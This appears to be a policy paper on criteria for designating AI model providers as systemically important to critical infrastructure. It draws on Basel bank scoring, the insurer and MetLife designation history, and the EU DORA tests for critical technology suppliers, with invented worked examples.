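# Criteria for Designating AI Providers as Systemically Important to Critical Infrastructure

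## AI providers, critical infrastructure and designation

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and other data and can do many different jobs, such as summarising a file, writing software or answering a customer's question. An AI provider is a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops these models and supplies them to others, either directly or through a cloud company (a firm that rents out computing power over the internet). Banks, power companies, hospitals and government departments increasingly use these models in work that the public relies on, and only a handful of firms supply the most capable ones. If one of those firms failed, many organisations could be disrupted at once. Governments have faced this kind of problem before, most famously with large banks, and responded by naming the most important firms and supervising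 them more closely.

UK financial firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers for AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that these suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems in the latest biennial AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, up from 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated "high materiality", roughly the ones that matter most to the business, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier.

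Those numbers don't measure dependence on AI providers, because an outside supplier may have sold the bank a narrow fraud detector that contains no general-purpose model. General-purpose models accounted for only about a sixth of uses in the November 2024 survey, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI failures at regulated firms. That share has very likely grown since. The same caution applies in other sectors. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), collects examples from many sectors, including grid maintenance, lending and the review of drug applications. But it also notes that banks have used AI to catch fraud for over a decade, and that engineers have long run machine-learning models on grid data. Much of the AI in these sectors is older, purpose-built software, and some of it belongs to the organisation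 that uses it. General-purpose models are newer and usually run on someone else's computers.

### From the operator to the model developer

Suppose a customer phones her bank about a card payment she does not recognise. The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the service. An employee opens the case in a program that the bank bought from a software vendor and clicks "summarise". The program sends the customer's recent payments and the notes of the call to the vendor's servers. The vendor's software adds its own instructions to flag payments that look odd, draft a reply and suggest whether to refund, then sends everything to a cloud company. The cloud company's computer, which has specialised chips, runs a copy of a general-purpose model that produces the summary and the suggested decision. The text returns by the same route and appears on the employee's screen a few seconds later.

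The model developer took no part in that exchange, but it trained the model, licensed it to the cloud company, and decides when to update or retire it. If the developer changes the model, the bank's program may give different advice even though it looks exactly the same.

In this example, the bank's only contract in the chain is with the software vendor. The cloud company and the model developer are fourth parties, meaning suppliers to a supplier, with which the end user has no contract. People commonly extend the term to firms further down the chain. The path is the same for a power company processing inspection reports on transmission lines instead of a card payment. If the power company's vendor relies on the same developer as the bank's vendor, the bank and the power company share a dependency that appears in neither company's contracts. Shelby makes this point about whole sectors, arguing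 that firms that build on the same few models acquire a common weakness that no single firm can see from its own position or fix with its own controls.

Financial firms must consider their reliance on a model developer even when their contract is with another software supplier, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They may find this difficult. In the British survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for the systems they had built, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

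Some chains are shorter. A large bank may deal directly with a developer. One firm can also fill two places in the chain, as Google does by developing models and running a cloud business. An operator can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the file of numbers that makes the model work, and run it on its own machines, so nobody upstream can switch it off. The chain also continues below the cloud company to chips, fibre-optic cable and electricity, so a power company may well depend on a model that runs on the power it sells.

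### Critical infrastructure, critical functions and designation

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health, such as power, water, payments and hospitals. ARI sets out the 2001 US legal definition, which similarly covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect. An AI provider that does not meet this definition still matters if some piece of critical infrastructure would stop working properly without it.

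Whether losing an AI model would stop an operator's service depends on what the operator uses the model for. A critical function is an activity whose interruption would seriously impair an operator or the service it provides. A bank might use the same model to draft its staff newsletter and to screen payments for fraud, but only the screening is a critical function. A regulator therefore learns little from how many banks use a model, or how often, without knowing what they use it for. In a British survey, firms classed only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, though the number of such systems rose.

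British financial regulators already make firms do this sorting for their operations in general. Shelby explains that a firm must identify its "important business services", set an "impact tolerance" for each (the most disruption it could tolerate), and show that it can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. A bank might manage for a day without summaries of card disputes, since staff can read the files themselves, but it might not last an hour without fraud screening. The same exercise would show which of the bank's uses of AI are critical, if the bank included its AI systems. Shelby complains that many firms do not seem to include theirs. One team checks an AI system for accuracy and fairness, another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a register.

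Designation is a formal decision by an authority to place a named firm under special duties or oversight. In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers to the financial sector, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* distinguishes designation from authorisation, which is a licence to do financial business that a designated supplier does not need. Regulators can demand information from a designated supplier, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and each bank stays responsible for managing its own suppliers.

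Designation of this kind is meant to protect the financial system. A hospital or water company that relies on the same supplier benefits at most incidentally, and its reliance is not the reason the supplier is designated. ARI has called on the US president to name AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which is different from designating a firm. Naming the sector would bring a lead agency and arrangements for sharing information about threats, but it would not by itself single out any company as more important than the rest.

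### Four ways a provider can fail its users

In an *outage*, the plainest kind of failure, requests return an error or nothing at all, and every operator notices within minutes. The cause can lie anywhere along the chain. ARI reports that Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A global outage also struck on 18 November 2025, the day EU regulators published their first list of critical technology suppliers to finance. The law firm Morgan Lewis drew the lesson in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some suppliers left off the list arguably met the criteria for it.

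In a *compromise*, the service keeps running, but an attack or a mistake has corrupted its output or security. ARI describes a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error in the instructions kept the code from running. A compromise can also happen without an attacker. Shelby uses the term "silent degradation" for a model that keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, for instance because the provider has changed the underlying model. Software that checks only whether the service responds will not detect this. For a bank, this is arguably worse than an outage, because staff know to stop relying on a service that is down.

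*Insolvency* means that the provider runs out of money. Users may notice nothing at first, because an administrator or a buyer can keep the computers running during legal proceedings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and records repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. These are judgements about the AI boom as a whole, not forecasts that any particular provider will become insolvent.

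In a *withdrawal*, the provider stops supplying its service, by choice or because a government orders it to. It may retire a model, leave a country or close a customer's account, even if it has no technical or financial problems. Providers normally give notice when they retire a model for commercial reasons, but a government order may come without notice.

A criterion that suits one of these failures can miss another. For example, a measure of a provider's debt is directly relevant to insolvency, but it would miss a debt-free provider whose corrupted update reached thousands of operators overnight.

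### Importance and riskiness

Systemic importance is how much damage a firm's failure would do to the wider system, regardless of how likely the firm is to fail. People often confuse it with riskiness, which is the chance that the firm fails.

Suppose a town has a rotting footbridge over a stream, with stepping stones beside it, and a sound modern road bridge that is the only way to reach the hospital. The footbridge has a one in five chance of collapsing this year, which would cost the town £10,000. The road bridge has a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing, which would cost £100 million. The expected loss is therefore £2,000 for the footbridge and £10,000 for the road bridge. An insurer would care about these expected losses, but systemic importance depends only on the cost of a collapse. By that measure the road bridge is ten thousand times as important, even though it is far less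 likely to collapse.

A firm's systemic importance depends on how much others rely on it, not on how likely it is to fail. Better maintenance makes a road bridge less likely to fall, but the bridge becomes less important only if people need it less, for example because there is a second road to the hospital. Similarly, an AI provider with superb engineers could top a list of important firms, while a shaky start-up that nobody relies on would not appear on it. Being listed is therefore not a criticism. Nor could a firm get off the list by being careful, which is desirable because supervisors largely want to secure that care.

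The separation is less clear for AI providers than for bridges, for two reasons. One is that the damage depends on how the provider fails. If a developer of open-weight models went bankrupt, operators could keep using their copies for some time, so the insolvency might do little harm. But if somebody had tampered with the model file before the operators downloaded it, all of them would have the tampered version. A single score would have to combine the firm's low importance in the first case with its possibly very high importance in the second.

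The other reason is that importance can raise the chance of failure, because attackers choose their targets. ARI points out that adversaries have limited resources and tend to consider both where a strike would have the greatest consequences and which targets are easiest to hit. A provider that serves half the banks in a country is worth more effort to corrupt than one that serves three of them. An importance score is still useful on its own, but where the failure in question is a deliberate attack, a high score also points to a greater chance of failure.

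### The position in December 2026

EU regulators have designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, and the UK Treasury has designated nine, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Business Quarter reports that the EU list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The full UK list in Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, includes none either. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such developers would probably meet the EU criteria in future, but set no timetable.

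Bank regulators use a more numerical method, scoring each large bank on measurable indicators of the harm its failure would do. A similar method might identify the AI providers whose failure, of any of the four kinds, would spread through critical infrastructure. Whether it could depends mainly on three criteria: interconnectedness (the links through which trouble at one firm reaches others), substitutability (how quickly and fully users could replace a provider with another or with their own fallback), and concentration (how heavily users of a service depend on a few suppliers).

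## How regulators score the systemic importance of banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, governments had no agreed way of telling which other firms they could safely let fail. The US government rescued the insurer AIG the next day, and several countries soon put public money into their largest banks. Leaders of the G20 economies then wanted regulators to identify in advance the firms whose collapse would do the most harm. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets common banking standards, designed a scoring method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has used it since 2011 to publish a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs.

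A bank on the list must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021) gives two reasons for this requirement. A bank pursuing its own profit may ignore the damage its failure would do to others, and creditors who expect a government rescue have little reason to restrain it. The score measures only the damage a failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

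### The sample and the indicators

Each year the Committee gathers data on the world's 75 largest banks, ranked by total exposures, which are roughly everything a bank has lent, invested or promised, with no discount for safe assets. Every bank on the previous year's list stays in the sample unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to drop it, and national supervisors can add others. The figures cover the whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries.

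The Committee then uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | Claims on borrowers abroad | 10% |
| | Liabilities to lenders abroad | 10% |
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms | 6.67% |
| | Liabilities to other financial firms | 6.67% |
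| | Securities the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody (securities the bank looks after for clients) | 6.67% |
| | Payments activity | 6.67% |
| | Share and bond issues the bank has underwritten | 3.33% |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives | 6.67% |
| | Level 3 assets (assets with no observable market price) | 6.67% |
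| | Securities held for trading or available for sale | 6.67% |

Each category reflects a reason why a bank's failure would do damage. If a bank operates in many countries, the authorities in those countries have to coordinate to wind it up. If it is very large, other banks can't quickly take over its business. If it owes a lot to other financial firms, it passes its losses on to them. If it dominates a service, such as payments, its customers have to find a replacement. A complex bank takes longer and costs more to wind up.

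The Committee set the equal weights by convention rather than estimating them from past failures. It defends the method as a whole by arguing that the approach covers many aspects of importance, is fairly simple, and is more robust than a statistical model or a short list of indicators.

A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the sample's total:

Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

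A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 basis points for size. The Committee combines the indicator scores within each category using the weights in the table, then averages the five category scores:

Total score = (cross-border + size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5

The one complication is that the substitutability score cannot count for more than 500.

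Because the scores are shares, they add up to about 10,000 across the whole sample, regardless of how the industry is doing. With 75 banks, the average is about 133. Most banks score well below that because the largest banks account for much of every total. A bank's score can also rise when its own business hasn't changed, because its rivals have shrunk.

### Buckets, surcharges and the 2026 list

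The cutoff is 130 points. The Committee sorts banks above it into buckets 100 points wide, each with a capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a 1% surcharge means €5 billion of extra capital.

The FSB published its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that it has 29 banks, the same ones as the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025).

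| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

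Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up one, to a 2% surcharge, and MUFG moved down one, to a 1% surcharge (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). According to Yicai Global, the FSB attributed the changes mainly to the size and structure of the banks' business, with the complexity category affecting scores the most.

The fifth bucket is intentionally empty. Its surcharge is one percentage point higher than the fourth's, to discourage JPMorgan or any other bank from growing into it. If a bank did, the Committee would add another bucket above it.

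Supervisors can depart from the scores by adding a bank that scored below 130 or by placing a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates. The Committee expects this to be rare and requires documented evidence about the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. To guard against favouritism, it demands a stronger justification when a bank's home supervisor asks for a lower surcharge than when it asks for a higher one. Foreign supervisors need a stronger justification to ask for a higher surcharge. The Committee then makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities take the final decision.

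### A worked example, and the cap on substitutability

Harbour Bank, an invented firm, is a fairly ordinary large bank except that it specialises in looking after investors' securities and moving their money. It holds 30% of the sample's assets under custody and handles 20% of the payments, 6% of the underwriting and 4% of the trading volume. These shares give it indicator scores of 3,000, 2,000, 600 and 400. Custody and payments each make up a third of the substitutability category, and underwriting and trading a sixth each, so Harbour's category score is (3,000 + 2,000) ÷ 3 + (600 + 400) ÷ 6 = 1,833.

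| Category | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | 400 | 400 |
| Size | 300 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 300 | 300 |
| Substitutability | 1,833 | 500 |
| Complexity | 200 | 200 |
| Total score (average) | 607 | 340 |
| Bucket | 5 | 3 |
| Surcharge | 3.5% | 2.0% |

If Harbour has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cap saves it from having to hold €7.5 billion of extra capital.

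The Committee added the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had a greater effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. This happened because these markets are more concentrated than lending. Dozens of large banks make loans, so even the largest has only a few percent of the total. A handful of firms do most custody business, and a leading one can have a share several times larger than its share of lending. The category has a weight of 20%, but without the cap it would account for 60% of Harbour's points.

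Because of the cap, Harbour could raise its custody share from 30% to 50% and its score would stay at 340, even though its customers would have fewer alternatives if it failed. The cap therefore removes most of the score's information on substitutability for the banks that are hardest to replace. Sylvain Benoit, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon, in *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019), studied regulatory data for 119 banks and concluded that the scoring badly distorts how capital requirements are distributed across banks. They proposed adjusting each category for how widely banks' scores in it vary, so that no category dominates merely because its market is unevenly divided.

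In the version of *Global systemically important banks* (2021) that took effect in January 2021, the Basel Committee committed to looking at other ways of measuring substitutability, "so as to allow the cap to be removed". The November 2021 version no longer contains that sentence. Risk.net's *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* found that JPMorgan and Citi had lower surcharges because of the substitutability cap, and that JPMorgan had benefited for ten years running.

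The US Federal Reserve calculates each bank's surcharge twice, once by the Basel method and once with substitutability replaced by a measure of short-term borrowing in wholesale markets, and applies the higher result. According to Walker (2026), *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under Basel's rules, and the gap is the widest on record, though reforms at the Fed could narrow it. Competent regulators can therefore set different surcharges for the same bank in the same year because they disagree about which indicators matter. Such disagreement would be at least as likely with AI providers, where the market is new and a few firms hold large shares.

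### What the method takes for granted

The formula is simple enough to apply to almost any industry. It works for banks because regulators had already met some of the conditions it depends on, and the others follow from what a bank is.

The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) set out how every bank in the sample should fill in the same return, and the Committee prescribes the exchange rates for converting the figures into euros. These common rules make a euro of lending at a Japanese bank comparable with a euro of lending at a French one, so regulators can meaningfully divide one bank's amount by the total for all the banks.

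Every bank in the sample must also send its supervisor the full set of data. National authorities must make every bank with exposures above €200 billion publish its 13 indicators, even if it is far from the list. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the totals, so an outsider can recalculate a bank's score. Reporting is costly for the smaller banks, and the threshold may rise. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that a €350 billion threshold would cut the pool of additional reporting banks by 60%.

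A large sample matters because the score is a share. The 75 or more banks in the sample represent global banking, so a bank's share of the sample is close to its share of the real total. In a sample of five firms, the average score would be 2,000, fifteen times the cutoff of 130, and a firm with less than 2% of the market could score above the cutoff. The number 130 also has no meaning outside banking. The Committee set the cutoff and the bucket thresholds using data from the end of 2012, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025), and they reflect where it made sense to draw lines among the banks of that time.

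Finally, the method assumes that failure means insolvency. A bank that fails can't pay what it owes, so the amount it owes to other financial firms is a good indication of how much they would lose. The remedy is extra capital, which makes insolvency less likely. But an AI provider can fail its users without becoming insolvent, and extra capital would not restore a service after an outage. Payments activity is the closest the Basel method comes to measuring dependence on a service, since a bank's customers need payments to go through whether or not the bank is solvent. However, the Committee capped the category that includes payments activity.

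### Banks that shrink in December

Most of the indicators are amounts that a bank reports for the last day of its financial year. A bank near the edge of a bucket can cancel some contracts in December and replace them in January, a practice regulators call window-dressing.

A small, temporary reduction in activity can substantially lower a bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank has a total score of 335 and holds 9% of the sample's derivatives by face value. If it cuts its share to 7.5% for the last week of December, that indicator falls from 900 points to 750. The indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so the total falls by 10 points to 325, and the bank drops from the third bucket to the second. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, this lowers the capital requirement by €2.5 billion. If every bank shrank by the same proportion, the shares would not change and no bank would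 gain, but banks far from a threshold have little reason to shrink.

Several researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing the fourth quarter with the rest of the year. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank used supervisory data on European banks and found that systemically important ones cut back a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score or whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. These differences are better evidence than a December dip alone, because an ordinary seasonal slowdown would not depend on how close a bank was to a threshold. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve (2020) found that most of the reduction at American banks came from derivatives.

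The Basel Committee reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and warned that window-dressing could lead regulators to put banks in the wrong bucket or misidentify which banks belong on the list. Its researchers attributed around half of the year-end contractions they observed to window-dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The rest presumably had other causes, such as some European bank levies that also depend on year-end figures and many clients trading less over the holidays.

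The Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with the average of daily values over the whole year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). This would remove a bank's incentive to reduce its activity briefly in December, a practice known as window-dressing. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window-dressing. The industry has an interest in the outcome, and collecting daily figures for a year is a real expense. The Committee went ahead, and on 16 October 2026 it published final amendments to address window-dressing, together with a consultation on the wider method (Basel Committee, 2026). The amendments came after more than a decade of scoring, even though supervisors can inspect banks' books.

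### Comparison with measures from share prices

Economists have also tried to measure banks' systemic importance from their share prices, without any reporting by the banks. If investors know how firms depend on one another, share prices should reflect those dependencies.

*CoVaR* (2016), by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, starts from value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely, say in one week out of twenty. It calculates this figure for the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress, and again when that bank is in its normal state. The difference, ΔCoVaR, is the bank's contribution to the system's risk. If the system's one-in-twenty loss is 3% when the bank is healthy and 5% when it is in trouble, the bank's ΔCoVaR is two percentage points. Adrian and Brunnermeier also built a forward-looking version from characteristics such as size and leverage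 (how much a bank has borrowed relative to its own capital). They reported that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR in the 2007–2009 crisis, which makes it a useful but partial warning.

SRISK, from Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle's *SRISK* (2017), is an estimate of how much capital a firm would be short of after a severe fall in the stock market:

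SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected fall in the firm's shares)

Here k is the share of its assets that a sound firm should fund with its own capital, typically 8%. If a bank has €900 billion of debt and €100 billion of shares that would lose half their value in a crisis, its SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5 = 72 − 46, or €26 billion. Brownlees and Engle found that the measure ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005, more than three years before Lehman's bankruptcy.

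SRISK measures something different from the Basel scores, although its record looks better than any they can show. If two banks have the same debt, the one with more equity has a lower SRISK, even though its customers and trading partners depend on it just as much. SRISK mixes importance with riskiness, which the Basel method deliberately separates, so it is good at identifying large banks that are fragile but poor at identifying sturdy ones.

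The market measures also disagree with one another. Benoit, Colletaz, Hurlin and Pérignon (2013) compared the most popular ones on American financial firms and found that they identified different firms as systemically important. Each ranking looked much like a simpler one, such as a ranking by sensitivity to the stock market or by total liabilities. None of these measures works for a privately owned firm or a subsidiary of a large technology group, because neither has its own share price.

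The bank crises of March 2023 give a rougher test of the scores. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list when it nearly collapsed, and the Swiss government arranged its takeover by UBS within days, so the list included a bank whose failure the authorities were unwilling to risk. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month, had about $209 billion of assets and was nowhere near the cutoff, yet the US authorities judged the danger to the system serious enough to guarantee all of its deposits. The danger was that depositors at similar banks, who saw the same weakness in their own bank, might run too. A score that adds up one bank's size and links will miss that kind of spread.

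### Insurers, MetLife and the turn to activities

Regulators also tried scoring insurers. In 2013 the FSB named nine global systemically important insurers, including AIG, Allianz and MetLife, using a method from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). Like the bank method, it had five categories of indicators, but the weights were very different. Size counted for 5%, and activities outside traditional insurance, such as selling financial guarantees, counted for 45%. Ordinary insurance seemed much less dangerous than banking because policyholders, unlike depositors, generally can't demand their money back overnight.

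That reasoning eventually undermined the list, because if the danger lay in certain activities, several medium-sized insurers doing the same thing could cause as much trouble as one large one. In 2019 the IAIS adopted the Holistic Framework, under which supervisors monitor risks across the whole sector as well as at individual insurers. The FSB suspended its list and then dropped it in 2022. In November 2025 the FSB affirmed its use of the Holistic Framework but also published an updated list of insurers that must have plans for their own orderly failure.

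In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. By the end of 2014 the council had designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and MetLife challenged its designation in court.

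In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down MetLife's designation, for reasons relevant to any attempt to designate firms by their importance. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had promised to examine both how vulnerable a company was to distress and the harm its distress would cause. In MetLife's case the Council assumed the distress and looked only at the harm, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The judge also found that the Council had not properly supported its estimates of other firms' losses and should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in 2018.

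Much of the ruling rested on the Council's failure to follow its own guidance, and the judge did not hold that a systemically important firm must always be a risky one. Under the Basel method, however, the Committee forbids supervisors to consider a bank's chance of failing, while the Council lost partly because it had left that chance out. An authority that wants to designate firms by impact alone would be wise to say so in its rules beforehand and to show how it calculated the impact.

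The Council later released its remaining designated firms, the last of which was Prudential in October 2018. In 2019 it adopted an activities-based approach, under which it would first look for risky activities across the financial system and ask the regulators already responsible for them to act. It would designate a single firm only if that failed. The Council also committed to weighing the costs and benefits of a designation and the firm's likelihood of distress. It reversed these changes in 2023. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, objected that a designation under the 2019 process could take six years. In 2026 the Council proposed to look at activities before firms again.

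Both positions draw on the 2008 financial crisis. That September, a money market fund, a type of fund savers treat as almost equivalent to a bank account, could no longer pay its investors in full, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds across the country. A list of the largest firms would not have helped much, because the whole industry was promising to repay investors in full. Rules that cover an activity also treat competitors alike, so a firm just above a cutoff does not face heavy duties while its rival just below faces none.

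AIG shows why regulators might assess individual firms rather than activities. Through one small division, it had insured hundreds of billions of dollars of other institutions' debt, far more than any other insurer, and no single regulator had a clear view of the whole group. A review of insurance as an activity could easily have found the industry sound. The Financial Stability Oversight Council also has limited power over activities, because it can recommend that another regulator act but can't compel it to. If no regulator is responsible for an activity, there may be nobody to receive the recommendation.

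## How financial regulators decide that a technology supplier is critical

Until recently, financial regulators in the UK and the EU supervised banks but had little direct authority over the companies that ran the banks' computers. If one cloud company served half the banks in a country, supervisors could press each bank to manage its own contract, but nobody oversaw the cloud company on behalf of them all. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, began monitoring this risk in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and similar suppliers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

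The EU passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms deal with technology failures and cyberattacks, six months before Parliament created the UK powers in 2023. Under both laws, an authority can designate a supplier because of the damage its failure would do, however unlikely that failure is. EU supervisors start from numerical thresholds, while the UK Treasury forms an opinion.

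### The EU's two steps

DORA has four criteria: how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms relying on it are, whether it supports their critical functions, and how hard it is to replace. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the detailed tests. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets) apply these tests jointly. They first use numerical tests to cut thousands of technology suppliers down to a shortlist, then study the shortlisted suppliers in depth.

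To get through step 1, a supplier must pass every one of these tests:

| What the supervisors count | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Financial firms that use it for critical functions | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers |
| The assets of those firms | At least 10% of the category's total assets |
| Systemically important banks that use it for critical functions | One global bank, or three national ones, or one national one with a score above 3,000 |
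| Other systemically important firms that use it for critical functions | One clearing house, exchange, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
| Firms that could not replace it, or would find it very hard to leave | At least 10% of the firms in a category, on either measure |

This test uses bank scores directly. The global banks, such as BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, are the EU's counterpart to the G-SIBs. The national banks matter mainly to their own country's economy. They are also scored out of 10,000, but against other banks in the same country, so a bank scoring above 3,000 accounts for roughly 30% or more of its national banking system on the chosen indicators.

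The number of firms needed to meet the 10% threshold varies widely between categories. The EU has thousands of banks, so 10% is several hundred, but it has only a dozen or so clearing houses (firms that stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it), so two are enough. The regulation doesn't expressly require a supplier to pass the replacement test in the same category as the first two tests, so a supplier could perhaps pass those two on its banking customers and the replacement test on its clearing-house customers.

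All the counts cover only critical functions, so a bank that uses a model just to write its staff newsletter doesn't add to the developer's total. The Commission therefore set no separate threshold for DORA's criterion on critical functions and left that criterion to step 2.

In step 2 the supervisors judge how severe the effects would be if the service stopped, how many firms would feel them, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the supplier's customers depend on one another, for example because one bank processes payments for a dozen smaller ones. None of these judgements has a threshold. If the supervisors conclude that the supplier is critical, they must designate it after giving it a chance to object in writing.

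### An AI developer that falls short

Larkfield, an invented firm, develops a general-purpose model and sells it directly to financial firms. Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks, and 600 of them use Larkfield's model for critical functions such as fraud screening. These banks hold 45% of all bank assets. Larkfield's customers include two global banks and a systemically important clearing house. But only 100 banks call Larkfield irreplaceable, and only 300 say it would be very hard to leave. Those shares are also below 10% in every other category of firm.

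| Test | Needed | Larkfield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 10% | 12% | Pass |
| Share of bank assets | 10% | 45% | Pass |
| Systemically important banks | One global bank | Two | Pass |
| Other systemically important firms | One clearing house | One | Pass |
| Irreplaceable, or very hard to leave | 10% on either measure | 2% and 6% | Fail |

Larkfield's 45% of assets can't make up for the failure, so the supervisors would not reach step 2 or designate it.

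The last test is hard for Larkfield to meet because the 10% is a share of all 5,000 banks, including the 4,400 that don't use Larkfield. To reach it, 500 of Larkfield's 600 customers, or five in six, would have to find it very hard to leave. If Larkfield served 2,500 banks, one customer in five would be enough. The replacement test therefore becomes easier to meet as a supplier gains customers, even if each customer is no more locked in than before.

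The test also counts banks rather than their assets. If the 300 banks that would struggle to leave Larkfield were the EU's largest and held 40% of its bank assets, they would still be only 6% of banks. A supplier of old bookkeeping software to 11% of banks, holding 11% of assets, could pass step 1 if nearly all its customers would struggle to replace it and a few of them were systemically important. The test is therefore more likely to pick out suppliers of old software that is deeply embedded in a bank than suppliers of new software that a bank can replace.

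If most banks could switch to a rival the same day Larkfield's model stopped working, the outage would be a nuisance. Supervisors have limited time, so there is a reasonable case for not designating Larkfield as critical. But this reasoning can fail even for outages, because each bank assesses only its own ability to switch. If 600 banks all plan to switch to the same rival, the rival may not have enough computing power for all of them at once.

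The case is much weaker if the failure is a compromise. Suppose Larkfield releases a corrupted update that lets fraudulent payments through. The damage happens while the banks still trust the model, and being able to leave the supplier quickly helps only after someone notices the problem. The European Commission wrote the regulation with stoppages in mind. Its explanation refers to a "large-scale operational failure", and in step 2 the supervisors consider the effect of "discontinuing" the service. The regulation is therefore a poor fit for a supplier whose service keeps running but produces wrong output.

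### When the bank buys the model through a cloud company

So far Larkfield has sold directly to the banks. Suppose instead that only its 200 largest customers, which hold 30% of bank assets, have contracts with Larkfield, and the other 400 get the same model through contracts with a cloud company. If supervisors count only direct contracts, Larkfield supplies 4% of banks and now fails the first test, although the banks depend on its model as much as before.

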